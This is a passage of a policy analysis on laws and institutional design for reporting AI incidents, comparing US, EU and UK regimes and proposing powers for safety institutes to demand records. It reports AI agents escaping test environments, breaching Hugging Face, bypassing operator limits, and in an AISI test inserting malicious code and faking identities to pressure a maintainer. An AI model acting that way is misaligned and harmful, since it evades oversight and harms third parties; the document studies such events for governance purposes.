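California, New York and Illinois have the main US laws on reporting incidents that involve advanced AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence for future policy. The law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and lets government bodies check the claims. It has inspired the laws in New York and Illinois.

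All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define them using the same four categories. One category covers only harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A government would probably learn of an event that large without a report. Arnold and Llerena call this threshold an exceptionally high bar for a basic, cheap duty.

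According to Arnold and Llerena, existing laws also require reports to include little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. California would not have learned from such a report how OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, what instructions they had received, or whether staff had seen earlier warnings. An institute that received one would know which company to contact, but would have to rely on that company's goodwill for further information.

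Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which can choose whether to pass them to the federal government. In deciding, it must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. CAISI could therefore receive these reports but has no right to them.

Some state laws make sharing harder by restricting what the state can do with companies' assessments of how they use their own models internally. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to understand, because these assessments are among the most likely sources of national security information and an Illinois agency has little use for them on its own. The restriction probably makes companies more candid, but a legislature could get the same benefit by letting the agency share the assessments with CAISI under equally strict confidentiality.

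None of the three laws requires hospitals, banks or other deployers to report. If a hospital's chatbot contributes to a death, the developer must report it only if it finds out and the event fits one of the four categories.

### Federal requests and bills

The White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure on 9 October has since assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer dates the decision to the task force's first formal meeting, a few days after the demand. It is not yet clear whether CAISI will be involved. A War Department channel might suit reports of cyberattacks, but CAISI could find it difficult to get information from it.

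The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the next day is more useful, mainly for its definitions. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an AI agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator had set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the guidance does not treat the event primarily as a control incident. It defines near misses separately.

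The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, look for root causes and write up what they find. An institute would want all of these records. However, the broad US definition of an incident creates no legal duty, and the legal duties that exist in several states use a very narrow definition.

Congress may change current law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could be more useful than a reporting duty because the evaluators might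 notice incidents that the company had missed.

A new regulator in the Commerce Department would be in the same department as CAISI, but regulators normally need legal permission to share confidential records even within a department, and the bill would have to provide it. The main measures in these proposals apply to developers, which would leave out most of what hospitals and banks know. A separate proposal would establish CAISI in statute. That would not by itself bring CAISI any reports, but it would make it easier for Congress to name CAISI as a recipient.

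### The UK, South Korea, Japan, India and Australia

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the most recent systematic comparison of countries' rules, found that as of July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

The UK's institute, AISI, is one of the best-resourced, but the UK still relies on laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. For a case like the Hugging Face breach, the most relevant is data protection law. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that the duty to report a personal data breach is the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. The organisation that held the data must report the breach to the data protection regulator. AISI would have no right to see the report, and the organisation might not know that a particular company's model was responsible.

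South Korea has gone further than the UK. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their safety measures to the science ministry rather than the country's AI safety institute. This is closer to a duty to prepare for incidents than a duty to report each one. Japan's 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets the government study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, but it sets no penalties. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend a national database of AI incidents. Australia announced its institute that month and has so far relied mainly on existing sector laws.

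### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of these laws, since it was serious, involved a leading developer and affected another company. In California, where officials said that it fell below the threshold, only the category on models that deceive their developer could have applied. Arnold and Llerena go through that category's elements:

- **Deception.** The models bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but the law does not explain what deception means for an AI agent. The models may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not reveal whether they had tried to hide it.
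- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** This element was arguably met. OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to satisfy. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the link to a future event with mass casualties was remote.

Their main objection is that the law requires a report only once all of these elements are present, yet nobody can judge whether they are without an investigation. A report is meant to give the government the facts it needs to make that judgement. They would prefer a duty to report events that are likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. They would pair this wider duty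 with light requirements, such as periodic reports for less urgent events, and with powers to investigate when a short report is not enough.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI's public statements had not mentioned the notification.

Whether OpenAI had to notify the EU is disputed. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act's rules for such tests are written for planned trials, not escapes. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubted that the Act covered these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and this affected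 the EU market.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The text of the Act supports that warning, because the duties in Article 55 begin once a company has placed a model on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which gave the Commission a stronger case that the breach was reportable. If the same attack had come only from unreleased models, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

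That situation could become common. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers are usually the first to use their own most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. If the gap between internal and public models grows, more of the incidents that an institute most needs to study will fall outside a duty tied to market release. The Commission official's reading would solve the problem only for escapes that affect the EU market, and a court might reject it.

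The agents' first access to the internet, in May, probably triggered no legal duty to report it anywhere. It would fit the US federal definition of a control incident well, because the agents got past a limit OpenAI had set and the definition does not require harm to anyone else. But the agencies did not publish that definition until five months later, and reporting under it is voluntary.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

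GovAI argues that current laws do not reliably ensure that companies report AI incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. Its best evidence is that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from outside researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies' voluntary statements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The EU's rules dealt with the Hugging Face breach better than California's, but they do not require an independent investigation, and developers have no duty to share what they learn with each other.

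The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify which agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbour arrangements, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.
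7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would cover the May warning at OpenAI and nearly all of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October. The fourth addresses the problem Hugging Face faced when it could not tell for five days whose model had attacked it. The fifth may be the most useful to an institute and the easiest to adopt, because without it the other six depend on records a company may already have deleted.

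A reporting duty fails when the company does not notice the incident, as happened with the German wiki. Reporting laws would also need a duty to search for incidents, or enough outside access for someone else to find what the company missed.

GovAI's list also doesn't specify who should receive the reports. A state could adopt all seven recommendations and still send every report to its emergency services office and none to the national institute. A simple fix for compulsory reports is to require the recipient by law to send the institute a copy. Events below the threshold produce no report to copy, so the institute would need the power to request the records itself or a regulator willing to request them on its behalf.

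## Whether the institute should hold the power

A country can keep relying on voluntary agreements for access to incident records, give the institute its own statutory power to obtain them, give that power to a ministry or regulator that must share what it receives, or set up a separate incident body that serves everyone. For most countries, a regulator with a strict duty to share is probably the best choice, as long as someone other than the institute can investigate the institute's own mistakes. Giving the institute the power would be quicker, because it needs no new body, and could serve as a stopgap.

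| Option | Who can demand records | How the institute gets them | If the institute is involved in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Nobody | Companies choose to send them | It chooses its own reviewer |
| Power for the institute | The institute | Directly | It investigates itself, unless the law names someone else |
| Ministry or regulator that must share | The ministry or regulator | Copies of reports, and requests made on its behalf | A regulator can investigate; the institute's parent ministry is badly placed to |
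| Separate incident body | That body | As one user among several | The body can investigate |

### Proposals since 2024

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for an incident reporting system inside the UK government. It warned that without one the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would miss many incidents, including some caused by misaligned agents and some in the government's own use of AI. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* lists the first steps: extend an existing transparency standard to cover public sector incidents, ask regulators where the worst gaps are, and build a team in DSIT to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The database would eventually collect all reports from UK regulators, according to The Digital Insider's *Think tank calls for AI incident reporting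 system*. This is a version of the third option. The department would collect the reports, and the institute would use the early warnings in its risk assessments.

Agents of the kind the think tank worried about have since caused incidents. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

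The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, written when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for evaluations, carried out with sector regulators, that looked at how people use a system in a particular setting, and for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. It mainly concerned testing, but the argument applies equally to incident records. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that developers still dealt with AISI voluntarily and that AISI had no statutory power, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports.

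The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* is more cautious. It discusses a narrow bill within a wider legislative strategy, and advises keeping both as consistent as possible with American and European rules. It also recommends pairing any binding rules with incentives to comply, which might include clearer responsibilities for existing regulators. Consistency has since become harder because the EU, several US states and the White House now take different approaches to reporting.

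*The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (May 2026), a report from the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, argues that AI incidents are growing quickly while coordination between countries lags behind. It proposes an incident management network spread across countries, so that governments, international bodies and the leading AI companies can jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. A notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, one of whose affiliates co-wrote the report, says this infrastructure has six pillars.

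In October 2026 the nonprofit said that to stop moderate incidents from becoming crises, governments need to be able to detect and respond to incidents quickly at home, and they need dedicated channels for warning other countries. The domestic part has to come first, because an institute with no right to see its own country's records has little to send through an international channel.

### What UK ministers have promised

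In January 2025 the UK government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The stated purpose of the statutory footing was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. An act of Parliament can make a body permanent without giving it the power to demand documents. Neither promise has become law.

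By April 2026 the government's emphasis had shifted to regulation at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an answer from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, that the UK believes in regulating the vast majority of AI systems this way. AISI's job was to build an evidence base.

The Hugging Face breach prompted sharper questions from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. On 4 September its chair wrote to Narayan, by then Minister for AI and attending cabinet. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair asked him what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

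Three days later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also said AISI would supply evidence and expertise for work on the country's cybersecurity rules, but announced no new power for AISI and no new reporting duty for developers.

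The minister went further on 12 October, telling an audience at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The nearest thing to a concrete plan concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government will amend the bill, and quotes Narayan as saying that this includes reporting serious incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* says only that the government is looking at the plan.

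Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who are the victims. That would be a serious limitation, because a British hospital or water company might, like Hugging Face, be unable to say whose model had attacked it.

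On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that he wanted an international agreement that developers should report incidents quickly, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and he hopes the agreement will be signed at a summit that November, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Even if he succeeds, Parliament would still have to decide who in Britain receives the reports.

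### Keeping the voluntary agreements

Voluntary agreements give AISI more than early access to models. For example, developers let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A legal demand might never produce such help, because it depends on engineers at AISI and the developers working together.

Access is also easy to lose. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concerns that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing. The MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused access.

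In 2026 the difficulty came from another government. AISI said in a letter published in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (Indian Express) cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Infosecurity Magazine states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the US. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and by 12 October AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

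Even when it works well, this arrangement gives the institute no right to be told about an incident. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the company and the government disagree about safety. Agreements are still worth keeping for testing, whichever body gets the power to access records.

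### The case against a power for the institute

Developers may cooperate less with an institute that can compel them. A company that gives AISI access to an unreleased model does so partly because AISI cannot use what it sees to punish anyone. If the same staff could issue information notices, lawyers might join every call, engineers might write less down, and the company might start giving AISI only the legal minimum. Britain also has little leverage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. If Britain gained a legal right to incident records, it could lose the early testing that makes its institute valuable.

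This fear is reasonable, but there is little experience to test it against. The EU's AI Office has powers of this kind, and OpenAI filed a report with it on the German wiki incident but none on RubyGems. The powers have therefore not ended contact, but they have not produced full disclosure either. Britain lost access in 2026 even though AISI had no power to compel disclosure, so lacking that power does not guarantee goodwill. The law could reduce the risk by limiting notices to incidents, and the institute could separate the staff who issue them from those who test models. Neither measure would eliminate the risk, especially in a country that developers could leave until last.

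Another worry is that a research body would gradually become a regulator. A power to demand records needs a penalty for refusal, and someone has to decide when a company has refused. After a serious incident, ministers might ask the institute whether the model is safe enough to stay on sale, because no other body would have the facts. Within a few years, staff hired to do research could be making decisions that Parliament never meant the institute to make.

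Parliament can prevent much of this by limiting the power to obtaining information and leaving penalties and safety decisions to others. The US Office of Financial Research already combines research with the power to demand data. But the legal limit is weaker where no regulator exists. If AISI were the only public body with both the expertise and the records, ministers would inevitably turn to it for decisions, whatever its founding act said. This is one of the better reasons to create a regulator alongside it.

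Sector regulators also have a strong claim to the records, because they understand the context. A medical regulator knows how a hospital ward works and can tell a software fault from a staffing problem. An expert on language models might recommend retraining the model when the hospital needed more nurses. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took this view in 2024, when it judged the UK's sector-by-sector approach to be right.

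That is a good argument for leaving sector regulators in charge of cases in their own fields. But it does not apply to an agent that escapes from a developer's test environment, which belongs to no sector, or to a single fault that appears in both a hospital and a bank. Regulators also have limited resources. The same committee called the £10 million then on offer to help regulators with AI "clearly insufficient". If regulators investigated cases in their own fields and sent copies to the institute, the institute could look for patterns across fields.

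Finally, a new power could mean more paperwork. A British bank might have to report one AI failure to its financial regulator, the data protection regulator and AISI, with a different form and deadline for each. The third report would take time from the staff trying to fix the problem. The burden might discourage small deployers from looking for incidents.

Organisations should report once, and public bodies should pass the report on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar standardised framework for the United States, which would include both mandatory and voluntary reports in one federated system. If a regulator already has a usable record, the institute should have to ask the regulator before it asks the company. The institute would then need to send notices only for events that no existing law covers.

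### A regulator that must share

Two parliamentary committees have recommended a new statutory body for AI rather than relying on the existing arrangement with AISI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single independent oversight body that would monitor harms, take complaints and impose sanctions across the whole supply chain.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's plan divides the work in more detail. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a release and suspend a service. Reporting incidents and near misses would be mandatory. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator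 would enforce the rules. The MPs want the bill in the next parliamentary session.

This arrangement deals with several of the objections. AISI could keep testing models as a partner while another body issued the demands, and companies would have one place to send reports. That body would also make safety decisions, which would otherwise gradually fall to AISI.

If regulators hold the power instead, they may not share everything an institute needs. A regulator reads reports to see whether someone broke a rule, so it may close the file on a puzzling near miss at a compliant company, even though an institute would want to see it. It might also withhold records while it prepares a case, or because it fears that sharing them would upset the firms it supervises. A law that only permits regulators to share records would therefore be too weak.

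The law should require the regulator to send the institute every AI incident report within days. It should also let the institute request more records, and require the regulator either to obtain them or to give written reasons for refusing. Article 77 of the EU AI Act, on equality bodies, could serve as the model.

A ministry could hold the power instead, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience envisaged. This arrangement would be faster to set up because ministries already exist, and a duty to share data with the institute would be easy to meet if both were in the same building. But ministries also promote the AI industry and use AI themselves. If a government department's own system had wrongly cut off people's benefits, a minister would have an interest in keeping the investigation quiet.

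### A separate incident body

The main attraction of a separate body is its independence from everyone, including the institute. Transport safety boards are the best precedent. Stein and colleagues note that the boards' monitoring and investigation have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. This suggests that investigation may achieve little unless regulators and companies are able to act on a board's findings.

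In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed an incident reporting hub modelled partly on the systems of the aviation and medicines regulators. Companies, researchers and the public could report to it. The hub would offer confidentiality, let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems, and publish a less detailed version of the data. Several organisations, including The Future Society and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, support the idea of a national database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

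A new body would take time to become useful. It would have to compete for scarce experts with AISI, which has over a hundred technical staff, and it would start without working relationships with developers. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes from earlier international crises that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. The UK is also funding an agent incident response capability that will gather its own records, and a separate body could easily become another place where reports get stuck.

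A smaller version would avoid most of these problems. Reports could go to the regulator and the institute, and a small permanent office could appoint outside investigators for the few most serious cases each year. The office could borrow technical staff from the institute for most cases and find them elsewhere when the institute was involved.

### When the institute is itself involved

AISI's own testing incident is the best argument against giving the power to the institute alone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that staff ran 122 times across seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project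 and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI responded quickly once it noticed. Its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI told the software platform GitHub about the incident before publishing an account of it, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had contacted.

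But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI's own choices contributed to it. The team had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

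In this incident AISI was both the deployer and the investigator. It said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, whose scope the two were still working out. On 23 October AISI (2026) published a further analysis of why the models had misbehaved, and Anthropic carried out its own. Both analyses are useful, but AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model that did most of the damage, so each had some reason to emphasize the other's contribution. METR has less at stake, though it would work on terms agreed with the body under review. GovAI says that the limited scope of this year's voluntary investigations, including the one into the Hugging Face breach, left important questions unanswered.

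Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in September that existing good practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, including AISI's. This was close to a finding of fault, but it came from a minister, without an independent investigation. If the National Cyber Security Centre investigated instead, it could end up judging its own advice, because it advises AISI on securing its test environments.

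If only AISI had held the power to demand records, it could have required Anthropic to produce logs of an incident that AISI had partly caused, but nobody could have required AISI to produce its own. The law should therefore treat the institute as a deployer whenever it runs a model, with the same duties to report and keep records as any other deployer. In those cases, another body should hold the power to demand records. This could be a regulator, or an investigator who is appointed by Parliament and reports directly to it.

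Ordinary parliamentary scrutiny would be a poor substitute. In a letter to AISI's director on 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm its request for a meeting. AISI had then offered a date when members would be away. The delay may have been simple disorganisation during a difficult summer, but a committee that struggles to arrange a meeting is unlikely to find the cause of a technical failure.

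### On whom a statute would place the power

AISI is part of a government department, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency within the US Commerce Department. Neither is a separate legal body. A law that said only "the institute may require records" would leave it unclear who had made the demand and whom a company should take to court to challenge it.

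In the UK, Parliament usually gives such powers to "the Secretary of State", and officials use them in the minister's name. That wording would still work after departments were reorganised. For example, Narayan was a DSIT minister in April 2026, and by September his post was in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But the power would legally belong to the minister, who could direct its use or decide not to use it against a company the government was courting.

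Parliament could instead turn AISI into a statutory body with its own board, budget and legal identity. This would protect it better from ministers, but it would take longer, and AISI might lose some of its easy access to government. A middle option is to give the power to the Secretary of State, with limits written into the act. Only AISI's director could use the power, and only for research into incidents, and Parliament would receive a yearly report on every notice issued and every request refused. If Parliament later created a regulator, it could transfer the power to that body and keep those limits.

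The choice is more awkward in the United States. Congress could give the power to the Secretary of Commerce or to the director of the standards agency, who would delegate it to CAISI. But companies take part in the agency's standards work largely because it does not regulate them, and they might become warier if it began demanding incident data.

CAISI's position is also weak. WSOC-TV puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, and now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, when the White House wanted a process for reporting AI incidents, it gave the job to a War Department official. A bill to establish CAISI in statute would make it harder to bypass, but would not fund the staff needed to read what companies sent. If Congress creates one of the proposed regulators in the Commerce Department,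 it would be better for that regulator to hold the power and be required to send CAISI copies of its reports.

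## Drafting a power to require records from companies

A law can obtain incident records from companies in three ways. It can require them to report certain events without being asked, let a public body demand specific records through an information notice, or require them to send aggregated data regularly, such as monthly counts.

| Form | What arrives | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
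| Automatic duty to report | A short account soon after the event | The company judges whether the event counts, and may not have noticed it | Rare, severe events |
| Information notice | Logs, software versions, internal reports | The public body must know enough to ask | Following up a report, or looking into an event below the reporting threshold |
| Regular feed | Counts by type, with the amount of use | No detail on any single case | Patterns of small events |

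For rare, severe events, the law should require companies to report each one and let the institute follow up with a notice. The institute learns from the report what happened and whom to ask, then uses the notice to get the logs. A monthly count of such events would be almost useless, because a single death would add only one to the total.

An institute needs a continuing feed of data to detect patterns of small events. If a hospital chatbot slightly underrates chest pain, no single case may look worth reporting, but nurses may start to override it more often. The feed has to include how much the tool is used, because counts alone can mislead. If nurses override a tool 40 times in 10,000 recommendations one month and 90 times in 30,000 the next, the count more than doubles but the rate falls from 0.4% to 0.3%.

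Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request, including the total volume of use and its breakdown by industry. They suggest modelling this on the aggregated data that payment companies already send to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). They also warn that a voluntary scheme may get the most information from the companies on the best terms with government, which would skew the data.

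### The 2007 statistics powers

The UK already has a law that lets a body with no regulatory role over companies demand their data. Sections 45A to 45G of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*, added in 2017, give this power to the UK Statistics Authority, whose executive office is the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The government had considered a power over public bodies alone, but according to its *Consultation Stage Impact Assessment for power for UKSA to access identified data*, that would not have reduced the burden of compulsory business surveys. Data that a company already holds can replace survey forms its staff would otherwise fill in.

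The Act treats four groups differently.

| Section | Who holds the data | What the Authority can do | If the holder refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45A | Most public authorities | Accept data that the holder chooses to share | Nothing |
| 45B | Crown bodies, the Bank of England and two financial regulators | Request data, giving reasons and a date for a written reply | It can put the request and any reply before Parliament or the relevant devolved legislature |
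| 45C | Other public authorities, such as local councils | Issue a binding notice | The holder commits an offence unless it has a reasonable excuse |
| 45D | Businesses and charities, except small ones | Issue a binding notice | The same offence |

A supermarket that ignores the Authority can therefore be taken to court, while the Financial Conduct Authority risks only embarrassment in Parliament. An AI law with the same arrangement would be weakest against some of the regulators that hold the most useful records.

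A notice under section 45D can specify particular information or a kind of information. It can set one or more dates, so the same clause can require a single delivery or a regular feed. It can also require the company to consult the Authority before changing how it collects, stores or supplies the data. This consultation requirement would be valuable for AI incident data. If a developer made its safety filter stricter, the number of flagged conversations might jump overnight, and an institute that did not know about the change could mistake the increase for a wave of misuse.

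The company must comply unless doing so might prejudice national security or would break data protection law or the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which covers the interception of communications. The national security exemption is too broad for AI incidents. A developer could use it to withhold records of a model that helped someone attack a power grid, which is the kind of event an institute exists to study. An AI law should instead require the company to send such records through a secure channel to staff with security clearance.

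Section 45E requires the Authority to publish a statement of principles on how it will use these powers. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the first version, and did so in July 2018, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Better Use of Data for Statistics*. In the statement, *Statistics Statement of Principles and Code of Practice on changes to data systems*, the Authority promises to consult the company before sending a notice, look for other sources, keep costs in proportion to the benefits, and publish requests and responses by default. It will use compulsion only as a last resort, after senior staff on both sides have talked.

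Most of these promises would suit an institute, but the last-resort rule would not, because a statistician can wait a year for better price data, while an incident investigator may have only weeks before a company deletes its logs. The institute could still negotiate the contents of a notice, as long as it could first order the company to preserve the records.

Section 45F makes it an offence to fail to comply without a reasonable excuse, or to knowingly or recklessly give an answer that is false in an important respect. Directors and managers who agreed to the offence are also guilty.

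The Authority may use the data only for its own functions. It also needs the supplier's consent before it gives outside researchers any data that identify a person or company. Under section 39, anyone who unlawfully discloses such data can go to prison for up to two years. But section 39 allows disclosure under a court order or for a criminal investigation, so a company cannot be sure its records will stay out of a prosecution. An incident law meant to encourage candour would need to word these exceptions more tightly.

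A limit on use can also be too narrow. The National Statistician, Ian Diamond, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that data owners sometimes give permission for one defined analysis, but statisticians often need to explore the data. An institute looking for unknown faults would have the same problem. "Research into the causes and frequency of AI incidents" would be a better statutory purpose than a list of approved questions.

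### How often the ONS has used compulsion

There is no public evidence that the ONS has often compelled a company to hand over data. The UK government's *Mid-point report on use of the DEA powers* (2020) counted 27 agreements giving the ONS data under sections 45A to 45D, which were added by the Digital Economy Act (DEA). The agreements covered council tax records, hospital data and credit reference data, among others. The report also described "positive engagement" with large retailers over test versions of their checkout data, but did not record how many notices, if any, the ONS had issued.

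Progress with the retailers has been slow. Diamond said in 2023 that the ONS was working with checkout data from seven major supermarkets but was "not there yet". In February 2026 the head of the ONS still described the use of this data in inflation figures as planned (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Darren Tierney, Permanent secretary, Office for National Statistics*, 2026). Some of the delay must come from processing billions of records, so it doesn't prove that negotiation failed, but six years is too long to wait for incident data.

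*Transforming the UK's Evidence Base*, a 2024 UK parliamentary committee report, recorded almost universal agreement that statisticians and researchers were not getting the benefits promised by the 2017 legal changes. The committee blamed incentives rather than the law. One official said that the owner of the data bears the risk of sharing it, while the benefits may all go elsewhere. This evidence is mostly about government departments, and companies might behave differently, but it suggests that even a well-drafted power may go unused unless someone has the staff, budget and political support to use it.

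Although the ONS has relied on agreements, its power may still be useful, because a retailer that knows the ONS can compel it to provide data has more reason to agree. Nobody can measure that effect without knowing what retailers would have done if the ONS had no such power.

### An enforcement regulator's notice

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can use similar notices to demand information from online services when deciding whether they have broken the law. If a company fails to answer, Ofcom can itself fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The UK Statistics Authority cannot issue fines, so the company must be prosecuted and a court decides the case.

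A company's answers to Ofcom may be used as evidence to fine it for its conduct, so its lawyers have good reason to read each question narrowly. Answering the ONS carries much less risk. An AI incident law should therefore copy the 2007 Act's purpose and limits on use, but it needs a faster penalty than prosecution. The simplest solution is for the institute or regulator that sends the notice to ask an independent tribunal to impose a civil fine on a company that refuses.

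### Who may receive a notice

Drafters can list the types of company that must answer, or cover every business and limit the subject of the notice. Section 45D takes the second approach, applying to anyone carrying on a trade or business, whether or not for profit, and to charities. This wording would cover developers, deployers, cloud hosts and contractors who evaluate models, including nonprofit ones. It is the better choice, provided the notice can only concern AI incidents, because it would also cover types of company that do not exist yet.

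Section 45D excludes public authorities, so a parallel clause would be needed to cover police forces, councils and public hospitals, which make up most of Britain's hospitals. An English NHS trust would probably come under section 45C.

Evaluation contractors' notes could provide a check on the developer's account, like the one METR and Redwood Research provided after the Hugging Face breach. But a developer may show a contractor less if it knows that the government can demand the contractor's notes. The law could therefore require the requesting body to ask the developer first, and go to the contractor only if the developer's records are missing, incomplete or in doubt.

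Section 45D covers information "held by" the company, which could cause arguments about cloud storage. A hospital may say its supplier holds the logs, while the supplier says it holds them only on the hospital's behalf. Singapore's statistics law, as reproduced in vLex's *Statistics Act 1973* (1973), instead covers information that is "accessible to" the recipient or that the recipient derived from its business. An AI law could combine the two by covering records that a company holds or has a right to obtain from a supplier or another company in its group.

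### What triggers a notice and what it can demand

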